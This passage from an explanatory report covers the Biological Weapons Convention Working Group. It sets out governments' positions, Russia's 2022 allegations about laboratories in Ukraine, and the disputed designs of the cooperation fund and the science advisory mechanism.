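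Consensus and the role of the MSP will probably have to be settled as a package too, because both issues recur throughout the text on the two mechanisms and a government's position on one paragraph depends on what it gets in another. Meyer set them aside in August, which let delegates make progress on other issues but left the widest disagreements for a five-day final session.

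## What do the main governments and groups want?

Littlewood and Lentzos sorted the Working Group's members into three camps in December 2024. China, Iran and Russia want a binding verification treaty similar to the 1990s protocol. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union prefer to add separate measures step by step, some of them outside the Convention. A larger and more mixed camp, which includes Norway, Panama, Malawi and Singapore, is open to any approach that works, and many of its members would like some of the measures to be binding.

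Grouping governments into these camps explains the argument about verification fairly well. It explains less about the argument over cooperation, where the main division is between countries that export biotechnology and countries that import it. It also doesn't account for mistrust, much of which dates from Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine in 2022.

### Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

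After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States began paying to secure weapons sites in the successor states, and later to improve laboratories and give former weapons scientists civilian work. Russia took part in a related scheme and hosted its science centre in Moscow until it withdrew. In 2005 the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to cooperate on keeping dangerous pathogens and expertise from spreading. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) dates the start of Russia's campaign against such projects to about 2008 and identifies Georgia as its first target.

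On 4 February 2022, Presidents Putin and Xi said that biological weapons activities by the United States and its allies raised "serious concerns". Russia invaded Ukraine 20 days later and began to publish documents it said its forces had captured in Ukrainian laboratories, eventually releasing more than 300 pages. Zanders, who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, points out that many of the papers had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv. Ukrainian laboratories also destroyed pathogen samples on the advice of the World Health Organization, which wanted to prevent a release if fighting reached the laboratories, and Russia presented this as a cover-up.

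Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council three times between March and May, and UN officials replied that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note asking for an answer within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were barely legible, and promised a full response within 30 days of receiving better copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V.

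States Parties had held only one such meeting before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. That meeting was almost bound to end without a conclusion, as it did, because a finding needs consensus and both the accuser and the accused take part. Zanders recalls that the arms control lawyer Jozef Goldblat warned in 1972 that Article V consultations would not work between countries at war.

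The 2022 meeting held its consultations in private from 5 to 9 September. Russia raised four matters:

- a US patent for a device that it said could be useful in biological warfare;
- collections of pathogens in Ukraine that it said had little to do with the diseases common there;
- a Turkish-made drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol;
- Pentagon funding for Ukrainian laboratories.

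The United States and Ukraine answered with statements and technical presentations. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, read the published papers and sorted the other 88 delegations as follows:

| Position | Delegations | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged a violation | 1 | Russia |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought it had raised questions to answer | 8 | China, Cuba, Iran, Syria |
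| Rejected the allegations | 42 | EU members, Norway, Switzerland |
| Supported the Convention and the procedure without taking sides | 12 | South Africa, Chile |
| Took no public position | 25 | Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia |

Slides from the Russian Ministry of Defence's *U.S. Military Biological Activities* (2023) give a very different picture. They show a narrow majority of 22 states to 21 by counting abstainers together with supporters. Even Russia's supporters did not endorse its main claim. China went furthest, with its own list of questions for the United States. Iran defended Russia's right to call the meeting but did not join the statement that seven of the other supporters made with Russia afterwards.

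The United States later complained that, before the US and Ukrainian presentation had begun, Russia had already drafted a joint statement saying its questions had not been answered. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States regarded the consultation as "completed and closed".

In October, Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, using the same evidence. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. Mexico called the timetable unrealistic, and Norway objected that Russia had both made the complaint and written the resolution. A UN official told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

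The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China were in favour, the United States, the United Kingdom and France were against, and all ten elected members abstained. The resolution got two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. That count may be slightly too high, since Gabon had asked for an investigation six days earlier and Ghana, India and Kenya had been non-committal.

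Russia's best argument is about procedure. The Convention lets a state raise its suspicions, and the US Department of Defense was paying for work on pathogens in neighbouring Ukraine. No inspectorate existed to check what the work was for, partly because the United States had rejected the protocol. Many governments that disbelieved Russia accepted this last point, and some told the meeting that a verification procedure would deal with such questions. But Russia gave the existing procedure little chance to work. It does not seem to have consulted Ukraine before calling the meeting, and Zanders notes that it kept adding new charges, so the two accused governments could never finish answering.

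### How the affair affected trust

The dispute first caused damage at the Ninth Review Conference, where, according to Zanders, Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting or the Council's vote. It has continued alongside the Working Group. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats* (2024) describes the main forums on these weapons in 2023 as marked by "obstruction and disinformation by a small number of states". In September 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was still telling journalists that neither country had officially answered dozens of Russian questions, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД сообщил об итогах проведения семинара КБТО в Москве* (2026). Both countries' replies are among the more than 70 working papers from the 2022 meeting, so he presumably meant that Russia did not accept them as answers.

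The affair has also shaped what Russia asks for in the Group. It wants states to declare military biological work they carry out in other countries, which would cover the kind of projects it complained about. As a transparency measure, this seems reasonable and might have helped in 2022, but the United States and its allies have cause to suspect that Russia would use the declarations to make new accusations.

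There is similar suspicion about the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which lets him send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Russia proposed a resolution on the mechanism's guidelines in 2022, and the General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected it for the third time, with 30 votes for, 65 against and 77 abstentions. According to Lentzos, opponents said that the guidelines already allowed for updates, most recently made in 2007, and that the proposal would undermine the mechanism's independence. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other states, including China, Iran and Kazakhstan, again asked for a review of the rules, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

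### Russia

Russia wants a treaty with agreed definitions, lists of relevant pathogens and equipment, and quantities that inspectors could check. Western governments object that this approach does not fit a ban based on purpose. The case for it is that judging purpose requires trust, which is scarce, whereas a list applies to everyone equally. Russia also wants the report to separate what states must do from what they may choose to do, so that a voluntary measure cannot gradually become an obligation.

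Russia has also put forward detailed papers, including two in August 2025 on principles for the cooperation and science mechanisms. However, its record on procedure makes it hard to know how much it wants an agreement. It has prevented three annual meetings in a row from discussing substance, and in December 2024 it stopped a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early. In August 2025, Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that Russia seemed to use procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance, whereas Iran had long objected to the substance itself. He also found it odd that governments that had once refused other activities because verification was off the agenda might now block progress on verification.

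### Iran

Iran's main concern is access to technology. It argues that sanctions and refused export licences break the promise in Article X, and that only a legally binding agreement can fix this. The argument has some force, because a country under sanctions may struggle to buy laboratory equipment for ordinary medicine. Exporting countries reply that Article III obliges them to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon.

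Iran also wants all parts of the Group's mandate to receive equal treatment. It is unclear what that would mean in practice, since, as Guthrie points out, nobody has suggested that confidence-building needs its own negotiating body, as verification might. Iran may mean that other governments should not take the parts they like and leave the rest for later.

Iran submitted the only working paper available when the August 2026 session opened, titled "Prohibition of Attacks on Peaceful Medical and Biological Facilities". The Convention has no article on such attacks, but a conventional bomb that hits a laboratory could release a pathogen. This danger led the World Health Organization to advise Ukraine's laboratories in 2022. The subject is serious, but it is somewhat removed from the Group's seven topics and came up with only ten meeting days left.

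A week before that session, Iranian and Russian ministers met and agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, and their communiqué specifically named the Convention. CBW Events reported the meeting and observed that Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Guthrie had asked in February whether it was fair to say that a few delegations were holding up the process. In *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), he answered that the vast majority of delegates he had spoken to supported the overall package, though none thought that it mostly favoured their own side.

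He was probably right about most of the negotiation up to then. But in August the United States also stood alone on several points, so Iran and Russia were no longer the only obstacles.

### China

China also wants a binding protocol, and repeated this aim in a November 2025 arms control policy paper that called for "an effective verification mechanism". It would start by reviewing the work of the 1990s to see what is still useful. This is more flexible than reviving the old text, and it saves work because negotiators spent years on problems that remain.

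China also wants recognition for the Tianjin Guidelines, the code of conduct for scientists that it initiated. It first asked the Group to "endorse" the guidelines and has since accepted "acknowledge", but says it cannot accept weaker wording. It has spoken jointly with Brazil and Pakistan on science and technology. Although China sided with Russia in the Security Council in 2022, observers of the Group do not usually count it among the delegations that block consensus.

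### The United States

For two decades after rejecting the protocol in 2001, the United States preferred to rely on the Convention's existing tools. As late as 2019, it submitted a paper on how states could resolve doubts about one another through bilateral talks and diplomatic notes. It changed course in 2021, and by the end of 2024 its proposals were among the most ambitious in the Group.

In a paper revised in January 2024, the United States proposed that governments consider making some of the voluntary annual declarations legally binding. It also suggested a process for investigating serious suspicions and a network of certified laboratories, possibly shared with the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In November 2024 it went further and, with Australia, Bulgaria, Germany, Slovenia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, outlined an organization to help implement the Convention. Its staff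 could make familiarization visits to maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. Littlewood and Lentzos called the November paper more concrete than anything else governments had put forward in over two decades.

These ideas stopped short of reviving the protocol. The United States argues that states can start on useful measures without waiting years for a single treaty, which some might never join and which might still fail to catch violators. The weakness of this approach is that governments with more to hide could opt out of the most important measures.

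US policy changed again under President Trump, who in September 2025 proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Convention. That December the US delegation refused to endorse the Tianjin Guidelines on their own, although the United States had argued for endorsing them in 2022. In August 2026 the delegation asked to delete the sentence about them. It also questioned references to legally binding verification measures, opposed contributions to the cooperation fund from donors outside the Convention, and was the only delegation not to accept a compromise on geographical and gender balance among scientific experts.

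According to CBW Events, the position on donors seemed to mark a change in national policy, though the delegation had not made its concerns clear. None of these objections is a wholesale rejection like the one in 2001, but they make it harder for other Western governments to present Iran and Russia as the only problem. When Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same paragraph about declarations, Meyer remarked, "These meetings are funny because we can have agreement between USA and Iran".

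### The European Union and other Western states

The EU's position is between the American and the traditional ones. Its December 2023 paper envisaged national declarations, challenge or special inspections in cases of serious suspicion, and strong links to the Secretary-General's mechanism. Russia's attempts to rewrite that mechanism's rules therefore affect a central part of the EU's plan. Because the EU is not a member itself, it also has a direct interest in whether non-members can speak at meetings and pay into the new fund.

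Britain places more emphasis on national laws, because a government cannot vouch for laboratories it cannot control. Norway and Denmark have worked with African, Asian and Latin American countries, including Kenya, Thailand and Uruguay, on a joint paper about how to restart the discussion of verification. Like this paper, proposals from the more open-minded governments often bring together countries from across the old regional blocs.

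On cooperation, Western donors argue that practical help already reaches many countries and that new structures should build on it. The Global Partnership, a group of more than 20 donor states, has started over 311 projects worth more than $1.6 billion since 2016, according to Littlewood and Lentzos. Recipients can fairly reply that the donors choose what to fund. Sweden and Canada still insisted in December 2025 that payments into the Convention's own fund should be voluntary.

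### India and the developing countries

India wants any verification system to treat all States Parties equally. It also wants credit for past concessions. In August 2026 it reminded delegates that the cooperation fund had started as something all members would pay for, and had become voluntary only in the search for consensus. India has worked with both sides, writing papers with France on assistance after an attack and with the United States on national implementation. In December 2025 it hosted a conference in New Delhi on strengthening biosecurity for the Global South. This record helps explain why Meyer asked India to consult on sanctions, the hardest of the cooperation issues.

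The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group both want the Convention to deliver more cooperation. Uganda spoke for the Movement in August 2025, and South Africa spoke for the African Group. Their strongest argument is that helping poorer countries also improves security. A country that can detect and treat natural outbreaks is better prepared for a deliberate one, and COVID-19 showed that an infectious disease spreads beyond the countries least able to control it.

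These groups are less united than their joint statements suggest. In 2022 Cuba and Zimbabwe backed Russia's use of the consultation procedure, while South Africa and Chile hinted that Russia was misusing it. Just before the consultation meeting, Iraq, Jordan, Liberia, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uganda had joined the United States and Ukraine in praising what the American threat-reduction programmes had done for global health. Some developing countries thus saw the projects that Russia denounced as a form of the cooperation they wanted.

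South Africa supports the Article V procedure and wants a verification mechanism. Its position on funding is partly practical, because its financial regulations make voluntary donations difficult, though it could pay a fixed share. Pakistan has proposed a compromise, "voluntary but assessed contributions", in which each state would know the amount expected of it but would not have to pay. Some delegations worried that the expected amounts would become upper limits.

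Kazakhstan has the boldest institutional proposal, an international agency for biological security. The Convention lacks such a body, but few governments seem ready to pay for one. Kazakhstan has also helped sponsor experts from developing countries, and it now hosts the science centre that moved out of Moscow. It signed Russia's October 2026 statement, which suggests that it is trying to stay on good terms with both sides.

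### Why governments link the topics

Under the Convention's basic bargain, states give up biological weapons and accept controls, and in return keep the right to peaceful biology under Article X. Many developing countries believe the controls are better developed than the provisions for peaceful cooperation. They are therefore reluctant to accept scientific advice or verification, which they think might lead to further restrictions, unless they get something on cooperation at the same time. Donor countries worry that they will agree to a fund and the security measures will then stall.

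As a result, neither of the two mechanisms is likely to pass without the other, even though they have quite different functions. Their designs have become more alike for the same reason. Each would have one body open to all States Parties and a smaller one to do most of the work, and in August 2026 delegates reordered some paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. However, the smaller cooperation body would consist of governments, while the other would consist of scientists serving as independent individuals.

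Linking the issues has let each side accept measures it would have refused separately. It also gives a single objector more power, since a dispute about who may donate to a fund can delay scientific advice that nearly everyone wants. Delegates disagree about how far to take linkage. In August 2025, some wanted to adopt the two mechanisms early, others preferred a single decision that also created the verification body (the OEWG), and Iran insisted on equal treatment for the whole mandate. A year later, a few individual delegates wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, writing in CBW Events, thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol was the obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would have to balance the two mechanisms, but developing countries would lose their main reason to take part.

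The main positions as of August 2026, with later developments where noted above, are as follows:

| Government or group | Main priorities | Main reservations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Binding treaty with definitions and lists; declarations of military laboratories abroad; consensus | Speaking rights for observers; blurring of voluntary and binding commitments |
| Iran | Relief from sanctions and export refusals; binding treaty; equal treatment of topics | A package that leaves some topics for later |
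| China | Binding protocol that draws on the work of the 1990s; recognition of the Tianjin Guidelines | Further weakening of the text on the guidelines |
| United States | Practical measures without a single treaty; AI-assisted verification | References to binding measures; outside donors; the Tianjin Guidelines |
| European Union | Declarations and special inspections; a role for the EU as donor | Changes to the Secretary-General's mechanism |
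| United Kingdom | Strong national laws; practical cooperation | A single treaty as the only way forward |
| India | Equal treatment under any verification system; cooperation | Giving up more on the funding of cooperation |
| Non-Aligned Movement and African Group | More cooperation and capacity-building | Security measures without matching cooperation |
| Pakistan | Predictable funding for cooperation | Dependence on irregular donations |
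| South Africa | Verification; a fund with fixed contributions | Reliance on voluntary payments |
| Kazakhstan | An international agency for biological security | A Convention that remains without its own organization |

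## What would the cooperation mechanism do, and what is disputed?

The International Cooperation and Assistance (ICA) Mechanism would let States Parties propose projects in peaceful biology, choose among them and pay for them from a common fund. Delegates have agreed on much of the design but still disagree about who may pay into the fund, what donors should get in return, and whether the mechanism may examine the export refusals and sanctions that some governments consider the worst breaches of Article X.

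### Why many states call Article X unfulfilled

Article X provides for the exchange of equipment and information. States "in a position to do so" must also help to develop biology for preventing disease and other peaceful purposes. All States Parties must carry out the Convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

Few governments paid much attention to these promises at first. *BWC Article X* (2025), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, traces them to a draft that Bulgaria and other Soviet-bloc states submitted in 1971, with wording close to that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-aligned states added the duty to help develop biology, apparently without much opposition. The Non-Aligned Movement only later began to read the article as an obligation to actively support poorer countries' development.

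Developing countries now complain that they get too little help and often not the help they asked for, particularly when they want access to new biotechnology. They also object to export controls and sanctions that stop them from buying what they need for legitimate work. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela object most strongly to these restrictions, mainly those imposed by the United States. The accused governments reply that they already run many cooperation projects and do not restrict trade intended for legitimate purposes.

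The Convention sets no standard for how much cooperation is enough, so both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether anyone has broken Article X. Records of cooperation are also sparse. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference set up a database where states can offer or request help. Anyone can see the offers, but only States Parties can see the requests, partly because a request reveals a weakness. The conference also encouraged states to report regularly on how they carry out Article X. The Johns Hopkins researchers counted 39 reports, from only 12 states, the EU and the Global Partnership.

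Delegates spent much of the morning of 18 August 2026 discussing how often these reports are due. The 2011 English text uses "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. States that reported had always done so every two years, and the ISU found that most of the other language versions were clear. India still wanted to quote the original word because two Review Conferences had adopted it. The United Kingdom called this "nonsensical", according to the United Nations transcript. Delegates eventually settled on every two years, with the reports going to a new body within the mechanism.

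The Johns Hopkins study examined what delegations and other specialists want from Article X. Between June 2024 and January 2025, the researchers invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries to take part in interviews. They promised not to attribute answers, and used 67 thematic codes to record which subjects came up and which came up together. Because they chose whom to invite to get a wide range of views, their counts cannot show what share of governments holds each view.

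The researchers used the interviews to develop a framework of "pillars" that matches the mechanism's possible roles with the activities and resources each would need. They also reviewed governments' proposals and found that most had converged on a mechanism that would support cooperation without judging whether states comply with Article X. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement have proposed something closer to the Cooperation Committee discussed in the 1990s protocol talks. Some versions of that committee would have had the power to prescribe new measures and assess how well states were carrying out Article X.

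### How the mechanism would work

Annex II of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the design as it stood on 1 October 2025. It has five parts:

- **The Review Conference** would choose the members of the Steering Group, set a fundraising target and decide every five years whether to renew the mechanism.
- **The Steering Group**, made up of 20 states from all regions, would assess proposals and manage the fund. It would meet in Geneva for up to four days a year and online as needed.
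- **The Advisory Group** would consist of all States Parties. The annual MSP would turn itself into this group for up to a day, to approve the year's projects and discuss Article X more broadly.
- **The programme** would be the set of approved projects, which could include laboratory training, disease surveillance and help with national laws.
- **The fund** would be a voluntary trust fund at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, with the ISU as its administrator.

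The size of the Steering Group may have changed since. In August 2026, the United Arab Emirates mentioned 20 members and Australia mentioned 25.

Suppose that a small island state wants to equip a laboratory and train its staff to diagnose dangerous infections, at a cost of $200,000. Under the October draft, the project would go through these steps:

1. The government answers a call for proposals. It describes the project's aims, timetable and costs, and what it will need to keep the results going. The ISU advises on the design.
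2. The ISU asks other international organizations and funders whether anyone is already paying for the same work.
3. The Steering Group assesses the proposal using criteria that it has set itself, subject to review by the Review Conference. If the island state is a member, its representative should stay out of the discussion. The group then combines the proposals it favours into a draft programme, at least 30 days before the MSP.
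4. The Advisory Group approves the programme as a single package.
5. The government signs an agreement with the UN disarmament office, covering matters such as visas and customs duties, and pays its own share of the cost.
6. The ISU releases the money and monitors the work, which a UN agency, a regional organization or a non-governmental partner may help to carry out.
7. The government submits a final report, which other states can read in the Article X database.

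The package rule in step 4 stops governments from blocking individual projects in countries they dislike. But if the Advisory Group works by consensus, a state that objects to one project can hold up all of them. CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance* (2025) reported that some delegations in August 2025 wanted the larger Advisory Group to be able to question the Steering Group's choices. Others thought this would duplicate the Steering Group's work and risk deadlock. The October text is also inconsistent about how the Steering Group makes decisions. Under the main decision it works by consensus, but under its terms of reference it only has to "make every effort" to do so.

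Delegates have also argued about whether the Advisory Group should meet as part of the MSP or alongside it, a question linked to how much the MSP may decide. In December 2025 one delegate complained in a corridor that time was being spent on what to call a meeting of the same people in the same room while people were dying of preventable diseases.

Annex I of the draft would add smaller measures, including an international network for teaching biological security and a network of laboratories that could share training and expertise. Delegates mostly liked these ideas in August 2025, though some worried about duplicating existing networks. In February 2026, a small group proposed combining the Article X database and two planned online tools in a single portal, with voluntary contributions covering the set-up costs, according to CBW Events (2026). The portal would be more convenient but would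 not by itself make states post more offers.

### What a recipient would pay

The October draft encourages recipients to contribute to their own projects. The suggested share is 5 per cent for least developed countries and small island developing states, and 10 per cent for everyone else. Up to half of the contribution can be in kind, for example as laboratory space or equipment. For a $200,000 project the figures are:

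| Recipient | Total contribution | Most it can give in kind | Least it must give in cash | Left for the fund to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least developed country or small island state | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $190,000 |
| Other State Party | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $180,000 |

The contribution is "encouraged" but not entirely voluntary, because the fund would release no money until it received the contribution, and the Steering Group could consider a state's willingness to pay when choosing projects.

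Supporters of charging recipient governments argue that a government that has put its own money into a project is more likely to look after it once outside funding ends. Many delegations said in August 2025 that even a small charge would discourage some countries from applying. CBW Events described this as perhaps the strongest disagreement about the mechanism at the time. The amounts are small compared with the grant, but a health ministry with no budget for the project might still struggle to find $5,000 in cash.

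In February 2026 Meyer asked Anmol Sher Singh Bedi of India to look for wording that everyone could accept, and delegates then adopted the paragraph, according to CBW Events (2026). Some form of cost-sharing has therefore survived, but the 5 and 10 per cent rates come from the October 2025 draft, and delegates may have accepted different ones.

The version of the mechanism that failed in December 2024 would also have made access harder for states three or more years behind on their payments to the Convention, by adding extra decision-making steps. CBW Events' *Chair’s proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024) reported that some delegates feared these steps would shut out countries that needed help. A softer provision in the October 2025 draft would let the Steering Group consider a state's "financial commitment to the Convention".

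### Who would pay into the fund

Delegates disagreed for years about whether the fund should rely on donations or on assessed contributions, the fixed shares that states already pay towards the Convention's meetings. Assessed contributions would give the fund a steadier income and all States Parties a stake in it, but developing countries would be paying towards their own assistance. States Parties would also have to agree on a budget by consensus. Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) that these talks would be long and the resulting sum probably low.

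This seems right, since many delegations were already struggling to get their capitals to accept higher contributions for the Convention as a whole. Donations can vary from year to year, but supporters point out that the Arms Trade Treaty has a voluntary fund that works.

The August 2026 draft kept the fund voluntary. To make donations more predictable, the October version would have the Review Conference set a target for each five-year period and hold a pledging conference alongside its own meeting. It would also let governments use the UN's scale of assessments to work out their fair share of the target. Assessed contributions would still pay for the Steering Group's annual meeting, so donations for projects would not have to cover it.

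By then the main dispute was over whether the fund could accept money from donors that are not States Parties. The draft would allow contributions from UN agencies, regional organizations such as the EU, foundations, universities, non-governmental organizations and companies. On 18 August 2026 the United States objected to all of these, and CBW Events reported that every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider range of donors.

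Russia asked why. The US delegate replied that money from outside governments could bring outside pressure, and that funding from "multi-billion dollar corporations" would create conflicts of interest. The worry about companies is reasonable, since a vaccine manufacturer, for instance, might pay for projects that create demand for its products. The objection is much weaker against the EU, whose members are all States Parties.

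Other delegations said the draft already had a safeguard. States Parties would have to approve each outside donor through a written silence procedure, in which the secretariat circulates a proposal that passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The United States could therefore block any company it distrusted without excluding foundations or the EU. Ireland and several developing countries said the fund would need every source of money it could find while aid budgets were tight. Canada said it could accept small changes to the wording but called removing outside donors altogether "completely unacceptable".

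If the fund lost those donors, it could lose donations from others too. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to give money bilaterally if the EU could not contribute. Guthrie, writing in CBW Events in December 2025, suggested judging the mechanism by whether it brings in money that would not otherwise have been available. If donors only used it for projects they would have funded anyway, he wrote, it would be "a paper exercise". He was struck by how rarely delegates had discussed how to attract new money.

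According to the United Nations transcript, the small group on the fund considered splitting the contributions paragraph in two, but by the closing meeting it had not settled that paragraph or the one on observers in the Steering Group.

### What donors would get in return

The October 2025 draft would let a large donor send an observer to the Steering Group. The observer could speak and submit papers but not take part in decisions. A state, UN agency or intergovernmental organization would qualify by giving at least 10 per cent of the fundraising target, while a foundation, university, non-governmental organization or company would have to give at least 20 per cent.

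Supporters of allowing observers argue that donors give more readily when they can see how a fund spends their money. Sweden originally supported the thresholds for this reason. Critics thought the thresholds gave donors too much influence. Russia has also long objected to observers addressing the Convention's meetings.

By August 2026 the draft instead allowed any State Party outside the Steering Group to observe and speak, whether or not it had donated. South Africa had proposed an alternative with separate rules for states and for other donors. Samoa liked the open version because small countries rarely have the staff to serve on the group but may want to explain a project they have submitted. Australia, South Korea and Sweden objected that if everyone could take part, the Steering Group would become a second Advisory Group and take much longer to make decisions. Russia thought that admitting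 donors would look like "buying seats".

France offered to limit observers to written submissions. Australia said it could support this, but Russia still wanted to delete the paragraphs. India suggested that outside donors attend the Advisory Group, which is larger than the Steering Group and does not choose individual projects. That seems the best compromise available, because donors could ask questions in public and the Steering Group would stay small. Meyer disliked any link between money and access, which he summed up as "I pay, I go". He pointed out that someone in the Amazon might have useful knowledge but no money.

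### Export refusals and sanctions

The dispute over trade is older than the Working Group and has been much harder to settle than the design of the fund. When a foreign laboratory orders a fermenter, the exporting government can refuse a licence if it suspects the equipment will be used for weapons. Sanctions usually restrict trade with a whole country, often for reasons unrelated to biology. Negotiators discuss licence refusals and sanctions together, although the arguments for them differ.

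In the protocol talks of the 1990s, much of the disagreement was about who was responsible for carrying out Article III, the ban on helping others to acquire biological weapons. If each exporter is responsible for its own sales, other states have little standing to question a refusal, but if states share that responsibility, a buyer can reasonably ask for a hearing. Some governments therefore wanted a body to rule on refused transfers, and some wanted to end all restrictions between States Parties. They also accused the Australia Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, of discriminating against developing countries.

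One passage in the August 2026 draft revived this idea in a milder form. It would have had the mechanism consider obstacles to cooperation, assess export denials and recommend ways of preventing them. Australia asked to delete the passage, with support from the United States, Japan and Spain. Australia's delegate argued that a licensing system is robust only if governments can refuse licences, and that refusals depend on the end user, not the country. Canada objected mainly to the part about denials, because the Convention "is not an export control regime".

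Cuba answered that Article X concerns only peaceful uses, so discussing obstacles to them would not help anyone obtain weapons. Iran argued that the article could not be fully carried out if the mechanism ignored refusals. Niger, Togo, Venezuela and Belarus also wanted to keep the passage. The Netherlands could accept a discussion of obstacles as long as the mechanism did not assess denials.

Australia's argument is persuasive about export licences, and a review might also force an exporter to reveal the intelligence behind a refusal. But the argument does not justify sanctions, which apply to a country regardless of the end user. A committee under the Convention would, however, have no power to lift them.

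India and Norway then sought a text both sides could accept. They drew mostly on language from past Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and dropped the idea of assessing denials. Delegates considered the result in plenary on 20 August, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. They agreed on a subparagraph urging states to avoid hampering development and cooperation when they carry out the Convention. Cuba persuaded the meeting to refer to cooperation "for peaceful purposes" rather than for purposes the Convention does not prohibit. Meyer had preferred to refer to purposes not prohibited, because states may disagree about what is peaceful.

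The next subparagraph called on states to keep their national transfer rules consistent with the Convention's objectives and provisions. Russia proposed shortening this to "consistent with the Convention", and the United States agreed. The United States also proposed a new subparagraph on the importance of national export controls in preventing the spread of biological weapons. China responded by asking for the transfer rules to be consistent with Article X specifically, and Iran supported China. Uganda objected that the rules also matter when a country receives help after an attack, which comes under Article VII. Delegates ran out of time before they could agree.

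On 21 August delegates accepted an opening paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers, after the facilitators rewrote it to recall statements by earlier Review Conferences. Those conferences had noted since 1986 that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for purposes consistent with the Convention, so the new paragraph mostly repeats an old commitment. Delegates also agreed on one of its subparagraphs, but another was still open when the session ended.

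Delegates had accepted that States Parties may raise "opportunities and obstacles" in the Advisory Group, but had not agreed on what the group should do about the obstacles. India and Norway proposed that it consider ways of addressing "challenges" and produce a factual report. Cuba wanted this passage to mention obstacles too, and the United States would not accept the paragraph until delegates had settled related passages. The text would give governments such as Iran a regular place to complain about sanctions and refused licences, but no procedure for overturning them. India's facilitator told the plenary that many delegations could not be seen to give way on this issue before they knew what they would get elsewhere in the report.

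## What would the science advisory mechanism do, and what is disputed?

The Science and Technology (S&T) Advisory Mechanism would give States Parties regular advice from scientists on developments that could make biological weapons easier to produce or guard against. It would have no power over policy. Delegates failed to adopt an earlier version in December 2024, but by August 2026 they had agreed on most of the mechanism's structure. They still disagreed about consensus, the balance of experts and conflicts of interest.

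### Why a review every five years is thought too slow

Article XII requires Review Conferences to take new scientific and technological developments into account. A discovery made just after one conference can therefore go nearly five years without a formal assessment. Even then, the conference has to divide its time between science and every other part of the Convention. The 2018–2020 work programme included yearly meetings of experts on science, but the Convention has never had a standing body that could follow a question from year to year.

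UNIDIR's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (2023) looked at how a science advisory mechanism might work. By summer 2024, delegates' discussions of science were mostly about the mechanism, according to CBW Events' *Discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2024).

In one model, every State Party could send an expert to the advisory body. No government could then complain that other countries' scientists had made judgements on its behalf, and countries with little biotechnology would hear about new work directly. But a group of up to 189 people cannot easily draft a technical report, and its members might just repeat their governments' positions.

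The other model is a small committee like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve as individuals. A board that size is small enough to write a report together, but most countries have no national on it. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the members from governments' nominees. The BWC has no such official, so its member states would have to choose the experts collectively.

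### How Annex III combines the two models

Annex III of the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft combines an open group with a small committee, as the draft of December 2022 had done, and adds temporary groups for questions that need specialists:

| | Review Group | Reporting Committee | Temporary working group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | One expert from each State Party that nominates one | Up to 25 | Up to 15, including outsiders |
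| Who chooses them | Their own governments | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees | The group's chair proposes names and States Parties approve them |
| Meetings | Four days a year | Two meetings of three days each a year | As needed |
| Output | A broad annual review | An annual report with findings and recommendations | A report on one question |

A chairperson and two vice-chairpersons would lead the whole mechanism. In the October draft, the annual MSP would appoint them, but by August 2026 the draft had the Review Group choosing them each year from its own members. Delegates have agreed that the Review Group and the Committee will meet in person in Geneva, and that the Committee may hold informal online meetings as often as needed.

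Members would normally serve for three years, renewable once. To avoid replacing everyone at once, some of the first members, chosen by lottery, would serve only two. These terms fit awkwardly with having the Review Conference appoint the Committee, since the first ones would run out two or three years before the next conference. Another paragraph of the same draft leaves the length of the terms blank.

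The mechanism would cover benefits as well as risks. Its tasks would include advising on how countries govern research, on education and codes of conduct, and on science that could help carry out the Convention. Annex I also encourages governments to do their own scanning for emerging technologies, and asks the ISU to seek views from experts in different regions. Those measures don't depend on the mechanism, but they rely mostly on governments volunteering information.

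### How a question would reach governments

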